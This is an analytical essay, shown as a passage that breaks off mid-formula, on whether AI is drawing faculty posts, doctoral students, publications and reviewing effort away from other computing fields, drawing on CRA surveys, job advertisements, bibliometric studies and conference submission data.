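Wills warns that an advertised post is not a hire. One reason the two can differ is that many advertisements leave the choice of area open. A document from CRA (2024) includes one such advertisement, for four posts starting in autumn 2025. Two were in "core areas", with examples including programming languages, compilers and high-performance computing, but the department promised full consideration to candidates from any area. The other two were in AI, with "Data Systems for AI" among the suitable themes. The department could therefore fill a core post with a machine-learning researcher or an AI post with a database researcher.

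Stanford's advertisement for its November 2026 search, reproduced in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Computer Science Assistant or untenured Associate Professor*, invited applicants from every area of computer science, "spanning theoretical foundations, systems, software, and applications". This does not show whether Stanford will appoint a theorist. Departments that advertise broadly may be guarding against changes in research fashion, or they may expect most of the best applicants to work on AI and see no need to ask for it.

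Many advertised posts also stay empty. CRA's *Outcomes of Advertised Computer Science Faculty Searches for 2022* covers 148 institutions that had advertised 379 posts. They filled 289, or 76%, about the same proportion as in 2019. One in five institutions hired nobody, although this was rare at doctoral universities. In CRA's latest data, the success rate of searches for assistant professors, the usual entry rank, was 78%.

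Two invented examples show how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose that departments filled only 60% of their AI posts for 2026, because companies outbid them, and 85% of their other posts. The overall success rate would be a realistic 78%, and AI researchers would make up 22% of the new professors. Now suppose instead that every area had the same success rate, but a quarter of the posts outside AI went to AI researchers because the search was open. AI's share of new professors would then be 47%. Advertisements are reliable evidence that departments offered far fewer posts, but much less reliable evidence of who got them.

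The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) points out that researchers cannot observe employers' demand for people with computing doctorates directly and have to infer it from signs such as job postings. Wills's count, for example, leaves out a department that badly wants a networking specialist but has no permission to hire.

### Fewer professors after years of growth

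CRA's surveys of departments show a similar contraction. In March 2025, as universities became unsure of their federal money, CRA (2025) surveyed department leaders and heard from 134 of them at 126 institutions. Nine in ten had launched a search that academic year, and those with openings had on average 3.2 tenure-track posts and 2.1 teaching posts to fill. Some then reported pauses and freezes. In a later CRA survey of the same kind, the responding departments had at least 27% fewer open faculty positions than the year before. This is close to the fall Wills found by counting advertisements, so that fall is unlikely to be explained by where departments chose to advertise.

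The number of professors has also begun to fall. CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, a chapter of the 2025 Taulbee Survey, follows 89 departments that reported faculty numbers every year from 2020.

| Rank | 2020 | 2025 | Change since 2020 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor | 915 | 1,100 | +20.2% | −6.6% |
| Associate professor | 724 | 908 | +25.4% | −1.1% |
| Full professor | 1,316 | 1,310 | −0.5% | −5.4% |

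The fixed group of departments that CRA follows had about 160 fewer tenure-track professors in 2025 than in 2024. It was the first year since 2020 in which every rank shrank, but the total was still 12% higher than at the start of the period. CRA uses a fixed group because the mix of departments answering its survey changes from year to year, which alone could create a false trend. CRA acknowledges that larger and more research-intensive departments may answer more regularly. Smaller departments could therefore be doing worse than the table suggests.

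Departments expect to grow again. Those that answered the question had 1,475 assistant professors and expected 1,645 a year later, an increase of 11.5%. This forecast looks optimistic. In 2025 the surveyed departments filled 303 assistant professorships, but the number of assistant professors still fell in the group that CRA follows, because others were promoted or left. Adding 170 would take many more than 303 successful searches. CRA collected the forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026, the same season in which Wills found about a third fewer advertised posts. Departments may have reported the positions they had requested from their universities.

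Departments probably change direction mainly through retirements. Retirements made up 39% of the faculty losses that departments reported, moves to other universities 38%, and moves to companies 7.5%. When a specialist in operating systems retires, the department can look for another, hire a machine-learning researcher instead, or lose the post to a hiring freeze. Operating systems research loses a professor in the last two cases, but the loss is to AI only if the department hires the machine-learning researcher. CRA does not publish retirements and replacements by area, which would show better than any count of advertisements whether posts are moving from other areas to AI.

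Hiring counts also include moves between universities. About a third of the new assistant professors whose previous jobs CRA knows came from another school. When a department recruits a compiler researcher from another school, the number in the country stays the same unless the other department hires a new compiler researcher as a replacement.

### Doctoral students and their specialities

The 15% fall in new computer science doctoral students in 2025 followed several years of expansion. CRA reports that the departments it follows still took in 17.8% more new students than in 2020, and that their total number of doctoral students reached a record 10,056. In a broader comparison covering computer science, computer engineering and information, CRA also found a fall, from 3,419 new doctoral students to 2,982, or 12.8%.

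CRA asks about students' research areas only when they graduate, so its figures cannot yet show whether those who started in 2025 are moving away from databases or theory. Among the 2025 graduates, AI and machine learning again had the largest share, followed by human-computer interaction, security, software engineering, and robotics and vision. For an earlier year, Inside Higher Ed reported the AI and machine learning share as 28% of doctorates across the three fields.

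If AI's share of the posts advertised for 2024 had matched its 28% share of doctorates, about 242 posts would have been in AI. Wills counted about 182. By 2026 the two shares were about equal. The comparison is loose, because the doctorates cover more fields and come from a different year. Still, some of the rise in AI's share of posts may be departments catching up with a choice that students had already made. Those students presumably chose AI partly because they could see where the grants and jobs were, which suggests that some of the crowding out happened earlier, when students picked a supervisor.

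Only 17% of the new assistant professors came straight from a doctorate, while 38% came from a postdoctoral post, a temporary research job. The record number of graduates in 2025 will therefore compete for permanent posts over several years. Among US graduates whose first job CRA knows, the share going into academic work fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, while the share going to companies rose from 55% to 61%. Universities were cutting back during that year, so a shortage of openings could explain the shift as much as company salaries do.

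### Proposing AI to get a post

Harvard's science departments obtained posts during a hiring freeze by organising their requests around AI, according to *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026). Harvard had paused faculty hiring in March 2025. A year later David Johnston, the dean of science, told his department chairs that he planned to ask for roughly five posts and that the list needed "a coherent intellectual thread" and a link to undergraduate teaching. He proposed the use of advanced AI tools in science as the theme. He wrote that he strongly believed this was "our only opportunity" to bring in new faculty within the next year.

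It worked, and Johnston secured 5.5 authorisations. Two of the resulting searches are in statistics and AI. A third, shared by five departments, is for someone working between AI and the life sciences, and a fourth, involving physics and chemistry, is in quantum science and AI. The fifth is in landscape ecology, remote sensing and conservation. An ecologist who analyses satellite images may well use machine learning, but a description of the post would hardly need to mention AI. The post may have been relabelled to fit, which would have helped ecology by getting it a professor it would otherwise have gone without.

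Johnston, not Harvard's central administration, came up with the idea that the departments should choose AI, according to a spokesperson. Johnston had noticed how much effort the university's leaders were putting into AI, and told the chairs that this should make the request compelling. Money can change a field's direction in this way without anyone ordering it, because people who need permission to hire guess what will persuade those who grant it.

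Other sciences lost out only if Harvard would otherwise have approved posts for them. Johnston's email suggests that the alternative was no posts, but a dean trying to win over reluctant chairs had reason to make the opportunity sound unique. None of the five searches is in astronomy or mathematics. Abraham Loeb, an astronomer at Harvard, said it would be "prudent to wait a few years" before committing to a major round of hiring around a fast-changing technology.

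These posts are mostly outside computing, so they are better evidence about neighboring sciences than about computing fields such as databases or compilers. Harvard's engineering school, which houses computer science, advertised separately for someone "bridging AI with other areas of Computer Science". A systems or security researcher could apply only if their research involved AI.

Other universities have hired for AI in clusters, approving several posts on one theme and spreading them across departments. The University of Florida announced in 2020 that it would hire 100 faculty members to work on AI across the university. AcademicJobsOnline's *Job Listings* includes a "Tenure-track AI Hiring Initiative" at Boston University, with openings in electrical and computer engineering and in computing and data sciences. A cluster paid for with new money may not affect other areas at first, but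 they will have less money for hiring if the university later has to pay the cluster's salaries from the budget for replacing retiring professors.

Outside computing, philosophy departments have been advertising more posts in the ethics and philosophy of AI, which have created openings for some young philosophers. But philosophy has far fewer permanent posts than computing, so a handful of AI appointments can noticeably change what its graduate students choose to study.

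### The case for hiring AI teachers

Teaching gives departments a reason to hire in AI that is independent of research trends. Computing teachers in general are in short supply. In the departments CRA tracks, annual computer science bachelor's degrees rose by 48.5% in five years, to 32,266, and master's degrees rose by 62.5%, while tenure-track faculty grew by only 12%. These figures don't all cover the same group of departments, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

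Demand has since fallen, with 12.9% fewer new bachelor's students in computer science in 2025. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026), an Associated Press story, links falling enrolment to slower hiring of entry-level programmers. As its headline suggests, interest in AI has spread well beyond computing majors. A department with fewer students overall but crowded AI courses has good reason to give AI a larger share of its posts, even if it values its theorists as much as before.

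Separate AI degrees may add to the need for teachers. CRA's *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs* reports that in 2025, when CRA first asked departments about these degrees, 57% had no standalone bachelor's programme in AI and 58% had no master's programme. Departments that start one will need people to teach it, and may have to justify it to the university by showing that they have enough specialists.

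Universities have complained for years that they cannot find enough AI teachers. Academic Jobs repeats the complaint and says that the number of new doctorates is flat, but CRA reports record numbers. CRA's data on failed searches suggest that the main difficulty is persuading candidates to accept. Of the reasons departments gave for unfilled posts, 46% were that candidates had turned down offers and 21% were that the department could not find someone who met its goals. CRA does not separate AI from other areas in these data, but AI candidates probably have the most alternatives because companies also want to hire them.

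An unfilled AI post can hurt other areas without helping AI. A department might reserve a post for machine learning, fail to fill it for two years and then lose it in a hiring freeze, when a good networking candidate might have accepted it in the first month. An open search reduces this risk, which is one argument for the kind of advertisement Stanford placed.

A department that needs more teaching does not always have to hire a research professor. Departments in the CRA survey had 1,064 teaching professors, whose main job is to teach, and expected 8.3% more within a year. In 2025 they filled 80% of their searches for teaching professors, slightly more than for assistant professors. A department could meet much of the demand for introductory AI courses this way and keep its tenure-track posts for the areas where it most wants research. Advanced courses and doctoral supervision, however, need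 people who are active in the field. This is equally true of courses in operating systems, databases and cryptography, which will be harder to staff if a department does not replace the specialists who retire.

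## Counts of papers and of researchers who change fields

Papers record finished research from around the world, whereas job advertisements and department surveys mostly describe North America. Papers also name their authors, so one person can be followed from database research into machine learning, which budget data do not allow. However, it is hard to decide which papers are about AI. In a single catalogue, AI makes up between 15% and more than half of computer science, depending on the definition.

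### Sorting seven million papers

The largest recent count is by Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. It covers the 7,180,635 English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 that have an abstract in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. OpenAlex gives each paper a primary topic, such as "Distributed systems and fault tolerance", and Lu and colleagues assigned each topic to AI, systems or theory. By this classification, AI's share of papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, while the shares of systems and theory both fell.

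Three categories are very few for a subject this varied. Systems covers networks, security, databases, software engineering and some library science, so the categories would not show it if database research shrank while security grew. Theory covers algorithms, quantum computing, programming languages and program verification. Human-computer interaction is almost missing, because the list includes only one topic from it, on law and intellectual property in AI, and counts that topic as AI.

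The AI category is also broad. It includes image denoising, QR codes, recommender systems, fuzzy logic and information retrieval, and many of the people who wrote those papers would not have called themselves AI researchers. But the systems category includes intrusion detection and a topic called "Internet of Things and AI", where much of the work now uses machine learning, so there are errors in both directions. The trend is probably more reliable than the level, but it still includes some relabelling, because a networking paper that uses a neural network may be counted under an AI topic even though it addresses the same problem as earlier networking papers.

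Other researchers using OpenAlex get much lower figures. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts AI at 40.9% of computer science papers in 2024. *From inference to prediction* (2026) counts only machine learning and reports 15%, apparently for all years since 1990 combined. The claim that AI now makes up most of computer science therefore depends on Lu and colleagues' list.

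### Whether other fields publish less

If AI's share rose from 40% to 55%, the share of everything else fell from 60% to 45%. The number of papers outside AI would then have fallen only if computer science as a whole grew by less than a third over the eight years, or about 3.7% a year, because 45% of a total one third larger equals 60% of the original. Lu and colleagues do not publish yearly totals, so the growth rate has to come from another count.

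In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) analysed DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and found that the number of papers grew by about 5% a year between the early 2010s and the early 2020s. At that rate, the total would have grown by 48% in eight years, and the number of papers outside AI by about 11%.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) suggests a different answer. It gives the number of AI papers and their share of computer science papers for 2013 and 2023, which is enough to calculate the number of computer science papers outside AI.

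| Year | AI papers | AI share | All other computer science papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about 102,000 | 21.6% | about 370,000 |
| 2023 | 242,740 | 41.8% | about 339,000 |
| 2024 | 257,890 | 40.9% | about 373,000 |

The number of papers outside AI fell by roughly 9% over ten years, then returned to its starting level the next year. That jump of 34,000 papers is probably due in part to changes in the catalogue. Stanford HAI notes that the share of AI papers with no known country nearly doubled that year, to 39%, and attributes this to changes in OpenAlex's data. Over the full eleven years, the total number of papers grew by about 2.7% a year. If the total in Lu and colleagues' data grew that slowly, the number of papers outside AI would have fallen by about 7% between 2017 and 2025.

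The counts in one database therefore imply a rise of about a tenth, and those in the other imply a slightly smaller fall. Output outside AI was probably roughly flat while AI output more than doubled. That is a poor decade for a growing subject, but far from a collapse. It is also an average over many areas, some of which must have done worse. The AI Index also uses a narrow definition of "other". Its software classifies papers by their titles and abstracts, and Stanford HAI points out that fields from hardware to human-computer interaction now contribute to the AI total. Those fields could have grown even if the number of papers with no AI in them stayed flat.

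Data from selective conferences are more encouraging. In *Position*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) used 2015 to 2024 data from CSRankings, a public database that tracks professors' papers at leading conferences. The number of AI papers grew almost exponentially, reaching 21,400 in 2024. Theory, systems and the interdisciplinary areas also grew steadily, though their share of the papers at these conferences fell.

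### Papers and people

A paper count can rise because more people are publishing or because each person publishes more. Li and colleagues separated these two causes by splitting the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so four co-authors get a quarter each. The number of papers then equals the number of authors multiplied by the average credit per author. Nearly all the growth in computer science papers came from additional authors. For AI, which they defined by eight subject categories on the preprint server arXiv, additional authors accounted for 102.7% of the growth, a figure above 100% because average credit per author fell slightly.

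Li and colleagues did not test separately whether the same is true outside AI. If it is, a field with a flat paper count has about as many researchers as before. They also found that most people posting computer science papers on arXiv for the first time had already published elsewhere, so growth in arXiv counts reflects both more research and wider use of arXiv.

AI's share of papers is probably larger than its share of professors. In Chen and colleagues' data, AI professors publish more than twice as many papers each as professors in other areas. If AI had 55% of all papers and twice as many papers per professor, it would have 38% of the professors. Some of the difference in output could come from larger AI groups, in which more students write papers with each professor.

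Chen and colleagues also counted professors by field, which CRA's surveys do not. The number in AI nearly doubled in a decade. The numbers in systems and theory stayed fairly steady until 2023, then dipped in 2024, and Chen and colleagues suggest that AI may be drawing people away. A one-year dip is weak evidence, and their method could produce one even if nobody left. They divide each professor equally among the areas in which they publish, so a systems professor who starts publishing some papers at a machine-learning conference counts as half a systems professor, even if their systems work continues at the same pace.

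Researchers can change conferences without changing subjects. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) examines researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, who moved towards general machine-learning conferences. It finds that more of this shift came from sending the same topics to different venues than from taking up new topics. These researchers also sent fewer papers to the older general AI conferences, almost entirely because they now sent the same kind of work elsewhere. Their decline in papers at specialist language conferences, however, did reflect a change in topics. All of these moves were within AI, but a database researcher who publishes at a machine-learning conference may also have kept the same subject. CSRankings sorts people by venue, so it can't be used to distinguish researchers who have changed fields from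 those who want a larger audience for the same work.

### A more concentrated vocabulary

Lu and colleagues also tried to measure how narrowly researchers focus their attention. They took the ten most distinctive words from each abstract, meaning words common in that abstract and rare in others. For each year, they counted how many papers had each word among their ten, then calculated how unequal those counts were.

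Their measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 when every word appears equally often and approaches 1 when a single word has nearly all the appearances. With *n* words ranked from rarest to commonest, and *x*ᵢ papers for the word at rank *i*, the formula is

G = 2 Σ(*i* · *x*ᵢ) / (*n* Σ*x*ᵢ) − (*n* + 1) / *n*

The coefficient stayed near 0.26 from 1990 to 2017 and had reached 0.33 by 2025. An invented example shows the size of this change. Four words that appear in 4, 8, 12 and 16 papers have a Gini coefficient of 0.25. If they appear in 3, 7, 11 and 19 papers, it is about 0.33. The most popular word then has a larger share, but the others are still in use.

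Inequality in citations also rose, from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, before falling slightly. The break in the keyword measure coincides with the publication of the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. It appears whether Lu and colleagues take five, ten or fifteen words per abstract. More papers alone could raise the coefficient, since common words get more chances to recur, but computer science also grew a great deal before 2017 and the coefficient barely moved. AI writing tools may have made abstracts more alike since late 2022, but they came too late to have started the rise.

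This measure pools every field, which limits what it can show about the rest of computing. AI papers share a vocabulary, so growth in AI's proportion of papers is likely to raise the coefficient even if systems and theory papers are as varied as before. The measure therefore adds little independent evidence to the paper counts. Calculating the coefficient separately for systems and for theory would show whether those fields had narrowed too.

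### Movement into and out of AI

Lu and colleagues labelled each author by the field in which that author published the most papers each year. They counted a topic migration whenever the label changed from one year with a publication to the next. They found 918,862 migrations among the 3.7 million authors with at least two papers, or about one for every four authors, and 53.81% of the migrations were into AI.

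A big field receives many of the moves just because of its size. Suppose AI had 45% of researchers, systems 40% and theory 15%, and each researcher's label were redrawn at random every year in those proportions. About 40% of the label changes would end in AI and just as many would start there, so AI would have no net gain. The reported figure is well above 40%. More importantly, it is above 50%, so AI must have had a net gain, because a field that loses as many people as it gains can't be the destination of more than half the moves.

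AI's net gain was at least 70,000 moves in 36 years. About 494,400 moves ended in AI and 424,400 ended in systems or theory. The second group includes every move out of AI, plus moves between systems and theory, so departures from AI cannot exceed 424,400. Lu and colleagues do not report the number of departures, and the net gain could be much larger. For example, if 100,000 of the moves were between systems and theory, it would be 170,000.

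They write that AI had a net inflow every year, but their inflow rate counts people publishing for the first time and people who switch into a field, without subtracting those who leave. The rate is useful for seeing where people arrive, but it can't show that a field is losing them.

Many of the moves may also be small. Someone who writes one paper a year is assigned a field each year from that paper alone. If a database researcher publishes on queries, then on clustering, then on queries again, the record shows one migration into AI and one out of it, because the list puts clustering under AI. Errors in names also create apparent moves. Lu and colleagues checked 100 author records by hand and found 96% to be accurate. If the same error rate holds for all 3.7 million authors in their data, nearly 150,000 have someone else's papers mixed in, and a profile that combines two people will often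 seem to change field.

AI has probably grown more through new researchers than through researchers switching from other fields. Fewer than half a million moves into AI took place over the whole period, before subtracting moves out, while 5.3 million people published at least one computer science paper. This fits the doctorate figures, in which AI already has the largest share of graduates. A field like operating systems may be losing fewer established researchers than students who would have replaced them.

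*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides a second, much smaller count, based on 106,622 papers at 13 leading AI conferences. Most of the net flows between topics were also into AI, including a net gain of 213 from computer networks. The data include only people who have published at an AI conference. They therefore omit researchers who stayed in networking throughout, and cannot show how large a loss this was for networking.

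### Who moves

Lu and colleagues estimate that a researcher's chance of switching into AI peaks 31.8 years after their first publication, a measure they call age, and at the 82nd percentile for publications. Someone who first published at 25 would reach the age peak at about 57. They describe the typical migrant as a moderately established researcher in mid-career.

That estimate, however, holds everything else at its average, including the time a person has already spent in one field. Each additional active year in the same field lowers the odds of switching by about 18%, so ten such years lower them by 85%. The veteran most likely to switch is therefore someone with a long career but only an average time in the current field, perhaps because they have moved before or have always worked near the border of the field. A compiler specialist who has done nothing else for thirty years is very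 unlikely to switch, which makes sense given how hard it is to start again in a new topic.

The finding about researchers' standing depends on the measure used. The model has a positive linear term and a negative squared term, so its curve peaks at the first coefficient divided by twice the size of the second. With publications as the measure, the peak is at 1.083 / (2 × 0.658) = 0.82, or the 82nd percentile. With citations, it is at 0.490 / (2 × 0.150) = 1.63, which is beyond the 100th percentile, so the chance of moving keeps rising up to the most cited researchers. Lu and colleagues treat the two results as agreeing because the squared term is negative in both. But the results have rather different implications for the fields that lose people, because the researchers most likely to leave are solid contributors in the first case and the most cited in the second.

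### New words and new ideas

The most worrying claim is that computing outside AI is running short of ideas. Lu and colleagues treat each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. They count a noun as established once it has appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as new when it first reaches that threshold. They count it as dead after three years below the threshold, though it can come back. The share of new nouns rose after a neural network won the image-recognition contest in 2012 and again after the Transformer was introduced, but declined after each rise. AI's lead over other fields widened with each wave, and the share of new nouns outside AI fell below its pre-2012 level.

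Nouns are a poor measure of new ideas in some of these fields. In 2022 theorists found an algorithm that computes the maximum flow through a network in almost linear time, a major advance on a problem studied since the 1950s. The result would hardly register because the words "flow", "network" and "time" had been in use for decades, whereas the name of a new chatbot would register once enough people had written about it. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they used phrases instead of single nouns, but a better answer to an old question often needs no new phrase either.

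The ten-paper threshold also favours large and growing fields, so some of AI's lead is another effect of its size. A new term in a small area of programming-language research may never appear in ten papers a year, however good the idea, while a minor technique for language models can do so within weeks.

Lu and colleagues go further and argue that each breakthrough raises the number of ideas a field can sustain, after which the field exhausts them faster than before. They fit an S-shaped curve with a decline at the end to the number of ideas in use, separately for the years before 2012, from 2012 to 2017, and after 2017. The curve has six adjustable parameters and the middle period has only six yearly observations, so the curve could fit almost any data from that period, and its fit there is very weak support for a cycle. Lu and colleagues say that there is too little data for a firm conclusion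 about the years since 2022.

They found a similar rise and fall in structural biology after the spread of cryo-electron microscopy, a method for imaging molecules that came out of academic instrument-building. Perhaps new vocabulary always surges after a breakthrough and then tails off as people get down to using it. If so, the decline is not evidence of damage by AI in particular, and the low rate outside AI may mean only that those fields have had no comparable breakthrough lately. (Their paper has a separate analysis of peer review, which found that reviewers have become less confident.)

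### Narrowing inside AI

The concern that AI is converging on one method is older than the language models. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, studied AI papers on arXiv up to August 2020. They started with four arXiv categories that were plainly AI, then used the typical vocabulary of those papers to find AI work in other categories. They used software to sort the papers into 750 topics and discarded 193 topics that consisted mostly of stock academic phrases or were too short to interpret.

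Klinger and colleagues measured diversity in three ways. The first is how evenly papers are spread over topics. The second is how different the topics are from one another, regardless of their size. The third combines the two. A field with 90% of its papers on neural networks and the rest on logic, planning and probability would score low on the first measure but could score high on the second. They found that diversity had stagnated in the years before 2020, even as the number of papers grew rapidly. Research with company authors was less diverse than university research and more influential. It concentrated on deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, and gave less attention to other methods, to health and to the social consequences of AI.

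Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 papers from AI conferences and journals between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics and calculated a Gini coefficient for the topics' sizes. The coefficient fell until about 2012, meaning that papers were becoming more evenly spread across topics, and then started to rise. Lu and colleagues found a turning point five years later for computer science as a whole. The two results can both be right if deep learning first came to dominate AI research and the Transformer then drew in neighbouring fields, but the studies measure different things and don't establish that sequence.

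The counts below, from the last two editions of the AI Index, show how the smaller areas of AI are doing now. A paper can have several topics, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Topic | 2023 | 2024 | Change | Share of AI papers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 183,780 | 195,890 | +7% | 76% |
| Natural language processing | 41,400 | 52,990 | +28% | 21% |
| Generative AI | 13,070 | 34,210 | +162% | 13% |
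| Knowledge-based systems | 21,820 | 20,590 | −6% | 8% |
| Evolutionary computation | 17,340 | 17,460 | +1% | 7% |
| Multi-agent systems | 11,280 | 13,970 | +24% | 5% |
| Logic and reasoning | 12,000 | 11,500 | −4% | 4% |
| Robotics | 5,250 | 5,010 | −5% | 2% |

Knowledge-based systems, logic and robotics all had fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, while the total number of AI papers grew by 6%. These changes cover only one year, and most robotics papers are probably classified under engineering and so not counted here. Even so, a specialist in automated reasoning could have the same complaint as a specialist in databases, although every budget table would list the reasoning work as AI. But papers on multi-agent systems increased by a quarter. This old topic became popular again when companies began to build agents from language models, and some of the new papers may have little to do with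 the earlier research.

Research on AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, is another small area. Researchers at Georgetown University estimate that it made up about 2% of AI papers between 2017 and 2022, while the yearly number of safety papers roughly quadrupled. If the share were still 2% in 2024, there would be about 5,000 safety papers that year, about as many as in robotics. The Georgetown definition is fairly broad, and a count limited to the control of highly capable systems would be much lower. Safety research has grown very quickly from a small base because of the AI boom, while research on logic and reasoning has stayed roughly flat during the boom.

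## Conference and archive records

Counts of published papers leave out the rejected ones, which reviewers also have to read. At the largest AI conferences, about three quarters of submissions are rejected. Submission records therefore show how much reviewing the AI boom creates for other researchers, including some outside AI.

In most of computing, researchers publish their main results at annual conferences. Authors submit papers by a fixed deadline, and the organisers send each paper to about three researchers who know the subject. Each reviewer writes comments, gives a score and states how confident they are in it. Authors can usually reply to the reviews. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then recommends a decision.

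Reviewers read papers without pay, in hours they could spend on research or teaching. A compiler researcher who agrees to read six machine-learning papers has less time to review compiler papers, so a field can lose reviewing time to AI even if it loses no money or positions.

### Submissions

NeurIPS, for years the largest machine-learning conference, received 30,709 papers in 2026, more than three times the 9,122 it received in 2021 (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*). The table also covers its two main rivals, ICLR and ICML. The 2024 and 2025 figures for NeurIPS and ICLR come from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), ICLR's for 2026 from *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), and ICML's from *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026). The latest ICLR figure comes from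 *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026).

| Conference | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 15,671 | 21,575 | 30,709 | – |
| ICLR | 7,262 | 11,603 | 19,525 | at least 40,458 |
| ICML | – | 12,107 | 24,371 | – |

The 2027 figure includes only papers that had public ratings by early November 2026. The equivalent count for ICLR 2026 was 18,791, so the number of papers more than doubled in a year. AAAI, an older conference covering all of AI, received nearly 29,000 papers for its January 2026 meeting, over twice as many as the year before.

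Leading conferences in other areas of computing receive far fewer papers. SOSP, one of the two main operating systems conferences, received about 250 in 2024. CHI, the largest conference in human-computer interaction, received about 5,000 in 2025. The main theory and programming-language conferences typically receive hundreds, and the main database conferences roughly a thousand. ICLR received about 21,700 more papers in 2027 than in 2026, an increase more than four times CHI's 2025 total.

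These totals overstate the amount of new research because authors often resubmit rejected papers to the next conference, where they are counted again. NeurIPS alone rejected about 23,000 papers in 2026.

The mix of papers at a conference outside AI can also change while the number accepted stays the same. If a systems conference accepts 50 papers a year and the number about machine learning rises from 5 to 20, the number on everything else falls from 45 to 30. Organisers do not report the AI share of their programmes consistently, and anyone counting would have to decide how to classify, say, a paper on storage for training language models. The lists of accepted papers are public, though, so a careful count over ten years is feasible, and it would be better evidence about fields outside AI than the size of NeurIPS.

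### Who does the reviewing

Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that reviewers spent 184,000 hours on NeurIPS 2026, assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review. For the first round of ICLR 2027, they assume three hours per review and estimate about 375,000 hours. If reviews took equally long at both conferences, the combined total would be 217 working years at two hours per review, or 326 at three. That is about 7% to 10% of a year's work by all 3,318 tenure-track professors in the 89 departments that CRA follows. This comparison only indicates scale, since reviewers come from all over the world and many are not professors.

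At first the organisers found enough reviewers. Between 2024 and 2025, ICLR's submissions rose by 60% while its list of reviewers doubled, from 8,950 to 18,325, and NeurIPS's list also grew faster than its submissions. Area chairs were harder to find, and submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1 at ICLR and from 11.2 to 13.0 at NeurIPS. The following year ICLR's submissions rose by 68% but its list of reviewers grew by only 18%, to 21,674. By the first round for 2027, papers averaged 3.1 reviews each, compared with 3.9 a year earlier. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people, mostly reviewers it had rated highly in earlier years, to judge proposals for its 2026 workshops, and recruited 353.

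None of these lists includes reviewers' fields, so they can't show how many reviewing hours AI conferences take from databases or theory. A theorist who never submits to an AI conference can decline to review for one. The extra reviewing probably falls on people whose work overlaps with AI, such as systems researchers who build software for machine learning, because conference organizers in both fields want them as reviewers.

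Selection at NeurIPS was already rather arbitrary before the recent growth. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of papers to two independent committees, and each time the second rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. ICLR's ratings have become less informative since then, according to Arbuzov and colleagues, who define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' judgements have in common. In their simulations, a paper in the top tenth for quality had a 13% chance of rejection in 2023 and a 25% chance in 2027. Most of the damage in the last year came from having fewer reviews per paper and a rating scale with four levels instead of six. These figures come from a model, and Arbuzov and colleagues want conferences to adopt a reviewing process they designed. But if they are right, a hiring committee comparing a machine-learning candidate with a theorist may give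 an ICLR acceptance more weight than it deserves.

### Reviewers' stated confidence

Lu and colleagues examined 73,089 reviews of 26,731 submissions to 45 venues between 2017 and 2025. After converting each venue's confidence ratings to a scale from 0 to 5, they found that the average fell from 3.9 to 2.9. They also report a decline at non-AI venues. They suggest that AI has drawn many newcomers into reviewing, that more papers use AI methods outside their reviewers' expertise, and that organisers find it harder to match papers with experts.

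The spread of AI methods would matter most to the rest of computing, because a security paper could get a less expert review simply for containing a neural network. This can't be tested for the main non-AI fields with these data, because none of the 45 venues is a leading conference in systems, theory, programming languages or databases. The venues are yearly editions of 28 events, nearly all in AI, and nine of the venues are editions of ICLR. The few events clearly outside AI, such as a conference on power for spacecraft and a workshop on data governance, all date from 2023 or 2024, so they can't show a decline since 2017.

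The mix of venues also changed over the period. All the reviews from 2017 to 2020 came from ICLR, while most other venues entered the data in 2023 or 2024. If reviewers at one conference average 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 5, and reviewers at another average 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 4, these become 3.25 and 2.5 on a scale of 0 to 5. Adding the second conference then lowers the overall average even if no reviewer has become less confident.

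Arbuzov and colleagues found in ICLR's records that reviewers' stated confidence held at 3.6 out of 5 from 2023 to 2025, while the number of reviewed papers more than doubled. Confidence may have fallen at ICLR before 2023, or at other venues since, but the one-point drop is weak evidence that reviewing has deteriorated across computing.

### Making frequent authors review more

Several AI conferences now ask authors to review in return for submitting, and some tie the amount of reviewing to the number of papers. Lu and colleagues simulated such a rule to see whether it would narrow the range of research that gets accepted.

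The model has 100 scientists, each with interests represented by a point on a plane. Five prolific scientists submit an average of 20 papers per round and start with similar interests. The other 95 submit an average of 2 and start much further apart. Three reviewers score each paper, and the conference accepts the top quarter. Scientists' interests then move towards the papers they have written, especially the accepted ones, and their tastes as reviewers shift with them. The process repeats for 120 rounds.

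The score starts at 5 and falls with two distances:

score = 5 − 0.2*a*² − 1.5*b*² + random noise

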